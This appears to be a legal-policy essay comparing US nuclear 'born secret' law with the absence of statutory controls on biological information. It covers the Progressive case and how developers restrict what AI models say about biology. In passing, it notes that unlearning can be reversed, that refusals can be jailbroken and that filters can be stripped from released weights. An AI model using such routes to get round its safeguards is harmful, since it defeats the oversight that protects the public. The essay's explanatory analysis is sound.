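# Legal authority to restrict biological information, compared with nuclear Restricted Data

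## What it means for a government to restrict information

Governments sometimes try to stop true information from spreading because someone could use it to do great harm. In the United States, the law on this developed around nuclear weapons, where it is unusually strict because Congress made a whole field of knowledge secret by statute. Biology has no such statute, although a dangerous pathogen could also kill on a very large scale. The lack of one matters more now that AI systems can explain advanced biology to anyone who asks.

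Suppose a physicist with no government job, grant or access to government files works out a nuclear weapon design at home. The design is immediately Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes secret unless the government has declassified it. The statutory definition, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, including the physicist's own notes. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is legally secret from creation, no matter who created it and without any official decision.

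Suppose a biologist working alone finds a change that would let a virus infect vaccinated people. No statute makes that finding secret, and the biologist can ordinarily submit it to a journal. In a similar case in 2000, Australian researchers working on rodent fertility modified mousepox, a virus of mice, and found to their surprise that it could infect vaccinated animals. They published the result, and critics objected that it could be used for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's 2006 report *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* describes the episode and a repeat of the experiment that a US government institute funded in 2003.

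Physicists voluntarily kept fission results out of journals before the United States entered the Second World War, and the government then took over the secrecy. Biologists mostly kept control of their own rules. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed on limits for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and the National Institutes of Health based its rules on that agreement. The agreement covered which experiments to postpone and how to contain the rest, but hardly dealt with who might read the results.

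### Five ways to restrict information

A government can classify its own information, attach conditions to money, require a licence, punish disclosure, or obtain a court order.

Classification is an official decision that government information is secret and may be shared only with cleared people. National Security Decision Directive 189, issued by President Reagan in 1985, keeps the results of federally funded basic research at universities unrestricted as far as possible and makes classification the means of control where national security requires it. So a defence agency that wants a university's findings on a new weapon material kept secret has to consider classifying the work before it awards the grant. It cannot let the project run as open research and then pressure the researchers to keep the results secret, unless a statute gives it that power.

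A government can restrict information through funding conditions, which researchers agree to when they accept the money. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might become such research can still be funded after an outside review, but the scientists must first write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan can include controls on sharing information, such as warning journal publishers before submitting a manuscript. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose the grant and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

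Laboratories that take no federal money have not agreed to any of these conditions. The policy "strongly encourages" them to adopt equivalent oversight and suggests that refusal may count against them if they later apply for funds. According to its first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. The prohibition also excludes purely computational work, including building biological AI models, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

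A licensing rule forbids an activity until an official permits it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was most likely the export regulations, which let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Those regulations cover information as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order was the first time the government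 had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. The dispute concerned hacking, not biology, but the same kind of letter could cite any danger that the export lists cover.

A government that punishes disclosure prosecutes people after they speak instead of stopping them beforehand. Federal law, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly publish classified information about American codes and code-breaking, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Because the information is already out by the time a prosecutor acts, the law can protect a secret only by deterring people from disclosing it. However, the government has to prove its case to a jury.

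A court order is narrower and faster. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Such an order binds the parties to the case and those acting with them, who risk punishment for contempt of court if they publish anyway. Another magazine with the same facts can publish them unless the government finds out and sues again.

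These tools differ most in whom they can reach. Classification and funding conditions apply only to people with some tie to the government, such as a clearance, a contract or a grant. The government can restrict a biologist without such a tie only through licences, criminal penalties or court orders, and each of these needs a law that describes the forbidden information. Congress wrote that description for nuclear weapons when it defined Restricted Data, and the government enforces it through criminal penalties and court orders. There is no general definition of restricted information for biology.

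### Where a developer can make an AI system withhold knowledge

A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text and stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The developer can intervene at four points between that text and the output a user sees.

The earliest way for a developer to limit what an AI model knows is to leave material out of its training data, such as papers on how particular viruses become more transmissible. Someone must decide what is dangerous before training starts, and the same papers may contain useful information about vaccines. The omission also does little good if the finished model can search the web and read the missing papers.

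A developer can instead train a model on everything and later try to remove some of the knowledge, a technique called unlearning. The developer trains the model further so that it performs badly on the chosen subject, though this may also worsen its performance on related subjects. The removal tends to be shallow, and knowledge that seems gone can return after modest retraining, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do.

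Training a model to refuse certain requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to be able to refuse more conservatively, and across a broader range of dual-use subjects (legitimate subjects that could also help someone cause harm), for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. Trained refusals are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get the model to answer anyway.

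Filters operate outside the model. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check for protected biology tasks and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets a reply, but a less expert one. Anthropic wrote rules for what the classifier should catch, produced training examples from them, and trained the classifier on those examples. Changing what the classifier catches means retraining it, which is a much smaller job than rebuilding Fable.

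A developer can use data selection and unlearning to change what a model knows, or refusals and filters to control who gets that knowledge. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards step in. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over who gets the knowledge, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and train the refusals away.

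It matters to lawmakers whether a rule applies to an AI model's training data or to its filters, because a rule about filters looks much more like a rule about speech. It governs what a particular person may learn in reply to a particular question, whereas a rule about training data governs what a company may train a model on, possibly years before anyone uses it.

### Who decides at present

In the United States, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to restrict the biological information their models provide. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found in November that no federal statute gives an agency broad authority over AI or its use in biology. The only overarching biosafety and biosecurity rules it identified with enforceable penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed pathogens and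 toxins. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading AI models as "mostly voluntary".

Anthropic's August document describes how the company used that discretion to set and then loosen a restriction without a statute or a hearing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but chose a broad filter because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and because this let everyone else have the model weeks or months sooner. On August 7 it narrowed the filter, which in its own testing cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. The filter now allows most questions about lab results and symptoms but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the public version remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

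The June export order is an exception. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, but kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The same report describes a voluntary federal framework under which developers may offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

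A law could make choices like Anthropic's mandatory. A withholding mandate is a legal duty on an AI developer to keep specified knowledge out of a model or its answers. Even if such a mandate required exactly the filter that Anthropic already runs, it would raise a constitutional problem that the voluntary filter does not.

### The free-speech vocabulary

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict information. It says that "Congress shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech, and courts apply it to federal, state and local governments, including officials as well as legislatures. How strictly judges review a restriction depends largely on whether it blocks speech in advance or punishes it afterward, and on whether it singles out a subject.

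A *prior restraint* is an order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. The order against *The Progressive* is an example. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, because the public never gets to hear the speech and judge it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish two forms. In a "classic" prior restraint, the government forbids publication outright and must show that the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They put a scheme for classifying private AI research in this category, even though they see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for it. An administrative prior restraint is a permit system, such as government approval before a company releases a model. They expect courts to be more lenient with permits, provided that the procedure protects the applicant. The Supreme Court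 listed the required protections in a 1965 case on film censorship: a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a burden on the censor to justify the refusal. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, and their view of permits is a prediction, because no court has ruled on such a system for AI.

A *content-based rule* applies to speech because of its subject or message. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs directing people to an event. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that these rules were content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. A ban on explaining how to make a virus spread more easily would be content-based for the same reason.

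Most content-based rules face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A rule will normally fail if it restricts much harmless speech or if a less restrictive measure could replace it. Preventing a biological attack is among the most compelling interests a government can have, so the dispute would be over whether the rule is narrowly tailored.

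*Intermediate scrutiny* is the easier test for the government to meet, and it applies to rules not aimed at content. The rule must serve an important government interest and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. New York City once required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, to limit noise for the neighbours. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1989. It applied to every band regardless of what it played, and the city did not have to prove that it had chosen the least restrictive way to limit the noise.

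The categories overlap. A court order blocking publication of a virology paper is both a prior restraint and a content-based restriction, while a prison sentence after publication is only content-based. All of this also assumes that an AI system's output counts as protected speech, which courts have not settled.

### Why a company may refuse what the state may not forbid

None of these tests applies to a private company acting on its own. If Fable 5 refuses a virologist's request, the virologist has no First Amendment claim against Anthropic. A company also does not take on the government's duties by serving a large public. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a nonprofit running public-access television channels in Manhattan did not become part of the state by hosting other people's speech.

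Companies can therefore use less precise restrictions than legislatures can. Anthropic's filter deliberately blocks some questions that the company considers very likely benign, because a more finely tuned classifier would miss more dangerous ones. This is sensible engineering, but a statute requiring it would order developers to withhold speech the government knew was probably harmless. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why nothing narrower would work.

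The distinction between a government restriction and a company's own decision holds only while the company is free to choose. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but the distributors stopped selling the titles, and in 1963 the Supreme Court treated the arrangement as a prior restraint by the state. In 2024 the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private firms but may not coerce them into suppressing someone else's speech. It is hard to say whether commitments like those Anthropic gave in June, with the export order still in force, result from persuasion or coercion. If the government used similar pressure to get a company to widen a biology filter, a court would have to decide whether the company had agreed voluntarily.

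## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret from creation

American nuclear secrecy rests on one statutory definition, and officials have mostly enforced it against private people by asking them to comply. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for atomic energy, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

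Other definitions in the same section broaden this one. "Design" includes the research behind a blueprint as well as the blueprint, and "research and development" includes theoretical analysis, so a page of equations can be weapon design data even if nobody has built anything. Read literally, the words about producing energy also cover an engineer's calculations for a civilian nuclear power station. Engineers can discuss such work openly today only because officials have declassified most of it.

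The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all information on the three subjects except what officials have removed from the category. A new discovery on one of these subjects is therefore secret before anyone in government knows about it, though the phrase "born secret" appears nowhere in the Act. Most other government secrets become classified only when officials classify them under an executive order. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, that the Act gives the government no power to put information into the category, only to release it. The Act does not call Restricted Data "classified", but that status follows from its provisions on declassification. The reason for this design was that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that any delay in controlling it would be unacceptable.

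The Act does not forbid a private person to make a nuclear discovery, but it controls who may receive the result. Quist notes that, oddly, someone without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act also lets officials remove information about other countries' nuclear programmes from the Restricted Data category, which implies that the category includes foreign scientists' discoveries from the start.

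### What changed between 1946 and 1954

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, introduced in December 1945, left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators could not draw a clear line between the two. They also worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The law that took effect on August 1, 1946 therefore covered nearly the whole field, on the theory that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. Anyone drafting a similar law for biology would also struggle to separate basic science from weapons information, because the same experiment can inform both a vaccine and a weapon.

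The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law but kept its basic structure. It changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly, mainly by adding the word "design" to the part about weapons. It made a larger change to the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the atomic programme from the Army, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". This test was severe because almost any useful fact about reactors might help a foreign weapons programme a little. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials can accept a small danger in exchange for a large benefit, such as cheaper electricity.

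The 1946 Act encouraged the spread of information to promote scientific progress. In the 1954 Act, Congress added industrial progress and public understanding as reasons to share information, and required the Commission to continuously review Restricted Data for material it could release.

Companies needed Restricted Data to design power reactors. Before 1954 the government generally showed the data to private people only if they needed it for defence work, although from 1951 the Commission let companies join study groups, and there were eighteen of these by the end of 1954. Congress expected a commercial nuclear industry when it passed the 1954 Act, but the Act contained no express provision for giving companies the data. In April 1955 the Commission therefore created an Access Permit Program, which let permit holders use Restricted Data for civilian applications in their business or profession.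 It also created a limited "L" clearance for less sensitive material, alongside the full "Q" clearance. A growing number of companies worked with the data, which stayed secret from the public.

### Crimes and court orders

The penalties for revealing Restricted Data depend heavily on what a person intended or had reason to expect. The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, applies to anyone who has the data, whether lawfully or not. A lesser offence, in the *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section, mainly covers people who work or have worked for the government.

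| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating data with harmful intent, section 2274(a) | Anyone who has the data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Communicating data despite a foreseeable harm, section 2274(b) | Anyone who has the data | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
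| Acquiring data with harmful intent, section 2275 | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Disclosing data to an unauthorised person, section 2277 | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and anyone who conspires to pass on or receive the data | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and that the recipient is not authorised | A $12,500 fine |

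Until 1969, the most serious of these crimes could carry the death penalty. The government has ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 and 2275.

These offences are narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. For example, the text of section 2274 does not make it a crime for the physicist who designs a weapon at home to show the notes to a trusted colleague, if the physicist has no wish to cause harm and no reason to expect any. Section 2277 does not cover an outsider who acts alone. Publishing the notes in a magazine would be riskier, because foreign governments could read them and a prosecutor could argue that the physicist had reason to believe some country would gain an advantage. The statute does not require that country to be an enemy.

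The government can also try to stop a disclosure in advance. Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, when officials judge that someone is about to violate the Act, or a rule or order made under it, the Attorney General may ask a court to forbid the violation. The court may grant the order once officials show that the person is about to act. Section 2280 enforces the whole Act and does not mention publishing, so it has none of the protections that the Supreme Court later required for film censorship, such as a deadline for a decision. But because it applies only to violations, a government lawyer who wants to stop an article must first explain which provision the article would break. The government relied on this power against *The Progressive* in 1979.

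Prosecutors have seldom used the criminal provisions, and the best-known defendants were insiders or people working with them. In 2013 Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, pleaded guilty after offering nuclear weapons help to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. In 2022 Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the Navy, and his wife Diana pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data about submarine reactors, and each received a prison sentence of more than nineteen years. Because all three defendants pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to prove to a jury that the data were genuine.

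A trial can reveal more than the original leak did, because the prosecution has to show that the material is Restricted Data, and any foreign government following the case then learns that it is worth having. The Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), guard against such confirmation outside court too. They forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on apparent secrets in open publications, on the grounds that a comment can do greater damage by confirming that the information is secret or technically accurate.

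Defendants can contest the evidence, for example by showing that the information was already public. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can hold closed hearings and let the prosecution use unclassified summaries in place of secret documents. If a summary would not allow a fair defence, the government may have to choose between revealing the secret and having the charge dismissed.

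The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, shows how hard such a trial would be. In 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, most of them under the Atomic Energy Act, for copying files on weapon design. Lee's lawyers argued that most of the material was already public. Jurors could hardly have judged that claim without seeing some of the material. In 2000 the government dropped 58 counts in return for a guilty plea to one, under a different statute. One reason was the risk that a trial would expose secrets, and another was that an FBI agent had withdrawn testimony damaging to Lee.

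### How information leaves the category

The Energy Department now does the Atomic Energy Commission's classification work. Section 2162 of the U.S. Code requires the department to identify and declassify data that it can publish without undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the release, and the President decides if the two departments disagree.

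Under the department's rules, the director of its Office of Classification first asks whether new information falls within the statutory definition. Such information is presumed secret until the director has decided. The director then uses two lists as starting points. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed secret. Basic science, expressly including biology and medicine, is presumed open, as is most civilian reactor technology apart from uranium enrichment.

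Next, the director considers whether publication could help a hostile state or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the whole system. The director must also weigh the public benefits of publication, including any contribution to debate, education or economic growth. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director may not classify the information. The rules also forbid officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

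Quist doubts that this last step is lawful. If the Act itself makes the data secret, an official who finds that they meet the definition has nothing left to decide except whether to declassify them, and the rules at that time reserved that decision for a different official. Quist explains that in practice, when the department evaluates new information, it considers both whether the information meets the definition and whether to declassify it. The rules still don't match the statute, because they describe a decision that weighs advantages and disadvantages, while the statute treats secrecy as automatic.

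Information can remain Restricted Data indefinitely because no date or event declassifies it automatically. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and any member of the public may propose that information be declassified. The presumption of secrecy for detailed weapon designs covers retired weapons as well as current ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a leak does not declassify information, although a sufficiently credible disclosure obliges the department to consider declassifying it.

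Information can also leave the Restricted Data category and remain secret. Information about how the military uses nuclear weapons can become "Formerly Restricted Data", a misleading name because the material is still classified, although military personnel can see it with an ordinary military clearance. Since 2013, the Energy and Defense Departments have been able to return weapon design information from this group to Restricted Data if they agree that it needs the stronger protection.

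### How officials have used the power against private people

Under Department of Energy rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify information that someone in the United States produced without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and neither official may delegate it. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not describe the information. The rules do not settle the researcher's legal position before such a decision, because they cannot narrow the definition of Restricted Data that Congress wrote.

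This safeguard could also disappear without any change to the Act. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule under which its classification rules would have expired after five years unless the Secretary extended them. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending. If the classification rules lapsed, the statutory definition and the criminal penalties would remain in force, but the requirement for a personal decision by the Secretary would end.

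Officials have rarely tested this power in public. Quist, whose account runs to 2001, describes five episodes in which control of privately produced nuclear information became an issue. In March 1950, *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine to remove parts of it. Without a court order, the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for the deleted material and 3,000 copies it had already printed.

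In the mid- or late 1960s, the Commission stopped private research on gas centrifuges in the same way. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Enriched uranium fuels power stations, but further enrichment can make it usable in a bomb. Four companies had received access permits to work on the centrifuges, and they stopped when the Commission asked them to. A few years later, questions arose about who controlled the results of a private company working on nuclear fusion.

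The government made its first formal decision under the special rule for private information on June 26, 2001, when the Secretary of Energy determined that certain information about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed the process to make fuel for power stations. The Act still applied because it covers the production of enriched uranium for any purpose. After the decision, the company and its American partners continued developing the technology under security controls.

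Of the five, only *The Progressive* refused to comply. Up to 2001, according to Quist, its case was the only one in which the government had sued a private party to control Restricted Data. The law could influence private parties without a lawsuit, since a company that held an access permit had good reason to keep the Commission's goodwill, and a publisher that received a request knew that the Act carried severe criminal penalties. Because almost everyone complied, judges had little opportunity to decide whether the government could constitutionally enforce born secrecy against someone who had never worked for it.

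### Why nuclear secrecy was workable

When Congress passed the 1946 Act, the United States was the only country that had built an atomic bomb. Its government controlled the main laboratories, the production plants and most of the secret knowledge. Congress only had to continue controls that the Army had imposed during the war, not recall information from the public. The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had developed with help from spies inside the American project. After that, secrecy could still delay other countries.

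There were also few enough experts for informal control to work before there was any law. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on nuclear fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a limited group of researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Scientists had already held back some work on their own initiative, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

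The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, then brought many of these scientists under military security rules. Each person received only the information needed for their task, a restriction that significantly delayed the work on at least one occasion. Quist suggests that leading academics were more willing to accept secrecy in peacetime because so many of them had already lived with it during the war. By 1946 many of the people who understood bomb design had worked for the government or its contractors, so officials knew who they were and could control their access through clearances and employment.

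Anyone who learned how to build a bomb would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. The government owned all such material in the United States until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. This physical barrier became more important as knowledge spread. The 1954 Act allowed the United States to help friendly countries build reactors, even though officials generally accepted that a country with reactors would gain the ability to make weapons. The government relied on safeguards to stop those countries from diverting nuclear material to military use.

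An American experiment in the 1960s suggested that building a nuclear bomb depended heavily on obtaining the material. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no plutonium to build it with. Biology has no equally strong barrier, because a small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a larger one.

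## The 1979 Progressive case and its meaning for language models

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Such a bomb uses an ordinary atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and only five countries had one. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, reports that Morland pieced the explanation together from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees and from other unclassified sources. The government went to court to stop the article. The case bears on AI because a language model can also combine scattered public facts into an explanation for anyone who asks.

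### From the magazine to the courtroom

*The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the article to the Energy Department on February 27 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 1 the department's chief lawyer called to ask the magazine not to print it, and the next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine answered on March 7 that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day under a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that lets it seek court orders against violations.

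Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, heard both sides on March 9 and issued a temporary restraining order. On March 26 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, to last until the court's final decision. Warren explained the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) and acknowledged that he knew of no earlier American injunction of this kind against a publication.

The order also restricted what the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, could say about the article. In a June interview with MPR (1979), a public radio network, he said that he could not discuss its specific contents, or confirm or deny what other publications printed on the subject. This made it hard for the magazine to explain the case to the public.

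### What the experts disagreed about

Warren relied on affidavits (written statements under oath), so lawyers did not question the experts in front of him. He considered appointing a neutral panel but thought it would only add opinions to both sides.

Hans Bethe was a witness for the government. In 1950, *Scientific American* had made cuts to his own article on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request. Bethe stated that sizable parts of Morland's text were Restricted Data. Despite some technical errors, they correctly described the weapon's essential design, which Bethe believed was unknown to scientists outside the government's weapons programmes. A physicist for the defence cited Bethe's 1950 article in arguing the opposite.

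*The Progressive* printed excerpts from the affidavits in its May 1979 issue, under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Physicists for the defence argued that a competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a diagram that Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, had prepared for the *Encyclopedia Americana*. One estimated that this would take hours rather than years. Government experts replied that producing Morland's text from public sources took extensive analysis and creativity.

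One defence affidavit suggested that people who work with secret files may be bad at judging what outsiders can deduce without them. The point is fair, but it also applies to the defence's own witnesses from the weapons laboratories, who already knew the answer when they judged how easily someone else could find it.

Five other physicists who signed affidavits for the defence could not legally read the article. The Justice Department did not give three of them security clearances before the hearing, and the other two refused clearances on principle. The government also had large parts of other defence affidavits placed in a secret court file.

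### Can public facts become secret when someone combines them?

The government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public. It argued that it could still restrict public information if someone compiled that information in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The government saw the danger in presenting certain concepts together for the first time.

James Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times Company, attacked this argument in "Born Classified" (1979), three days before the injunction. He pointed out that every invention combines facts in the public domain. If combining them is enough to create a secret, the government can claim any new idea about nuclear weapons, wherever it comes from. Goodale's example was John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who had designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Under the government's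 theory, a court could have blocked his paper too.

Warren accepted part of the government's argument. He wrote that the court had to give weight to the skill needed to recognise the relevant facts, ask the right questions and make educated guesses. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life*, a magazine anyone could buy. Very few of its readers could have done the calculation.

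However, Warren based the injunction on both assembly and his finding that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. In June he explained that possibly two of the three key concepts had already appeared in public sources when he issued the injunction, but the third had not. The case therefore leaves open whether a court could suppress an article whose individual facts were all public.

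The government still uses the idea in its own classification work. The Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations now provide for classification "by association or compilation", which lets officials classify a document because of what its unclassified parts reveal together.

### Why Warren stopped the article

The main obstacle for the government was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had begun to publish a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the Supreme Court refused, six to three, to stop them. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, wrote that the government had to show that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice Brennan's test was at least as strict, requiring proof that publication would inevitably and directly cause something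 comparable to endangering a ship at sea. James Oakes, an appeals judge who had voted for the *Times* in the same case, sets out both tests in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982).

Warren distinguished the two cases on three grounds. The Vietnam study described events three to twenty years old, while Morland described weapons then in use. In 1971 the government had also given no convincing reason why publication would harm national security, beyond some embarrassment. The difference Warren called "most vital" was that Congress had passed a statute specifically against disclosing Restricted Data.

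Goodale thought the statute did not apply to the press. It punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" the data, and the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case had held that "communicate" in the similarly worded Espionage Act did not include "publish". Warren disagreed, holding in a single sentence that these words include publishing in a magazine, and "discloses", at least, does naturally describe publication.

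Because the ruling emphasised a statute, it gives limited support for restricting biological information. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 as the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Warren also wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute. A government lawyer trying to stop a virology paper would have to rely on that statement, which Warren supported with one sentence and two citations.

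Warren then had to decide whether the expected harm was direct, immediate and irreparable. He did not think the article was a set of instructions, and wrote, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." A country would still need advanced industry and very capable scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. As an example, he noted that French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked an elementary point about nuclear chain reactions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

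The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Warren compared Morland's technical details to such information because a nuclear war could start without warning.

This reasoning loosened Stewart's 1971 test. Warren restated it as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", without the word "surely", and his legal conclusions refer to the likelihood of injury. He formally found that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, but the damage he identified was that some countries would develop the bomb faster. A country that still had to build the industry and the weapon would need years to threaten anyone. The finding therefore meets Stewart's test only if a faster foreign weapons programme counts as immediate damage in itself. Oakes later warned that several recent cases foreshadowed a "dangerous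 expansion" of the exceptions to the rule against prior restraint.

Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He gave this "disparity of risk" as one of his reasons for the injunction.

This comparison is weak because it leaves out probability. A small chance of a terrible outcome may justify a restriction, but only if someone estimates how small the chance is and how far the restriction would reduce it. Warren found that the article could speed up some countries' work, but did not estimate how much that would raise the risk of nuclear war. If judges compared only the worst outcomes, the government would win every case in which it could describe a catastrophe, including many about pathogens and AI.

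### Whose remark about recombinant DNA?

Warren's opinion mentions biology once, in his summary of a brief from the Federation of American Scientists, which was not a party to the case. In Warren's wording, the Federation suggested that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, might someday reveal means of destruction that "ought not be published".

The federation argued that a technology like recombinant DNA might produce both dangerous details and policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. It thought the two sides in such disputes should settle them privately instead of in open court, and was not arguing that courts should censor biology.

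Warren said the brief had greatly impressed him, and on the morning of March 26 he offered the parties mediation. Two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer or retired judge would have had ten days to negotiate over the deletions. The mediation did not go ahead, and Warren issued the injunction that day.

### How the secret came out

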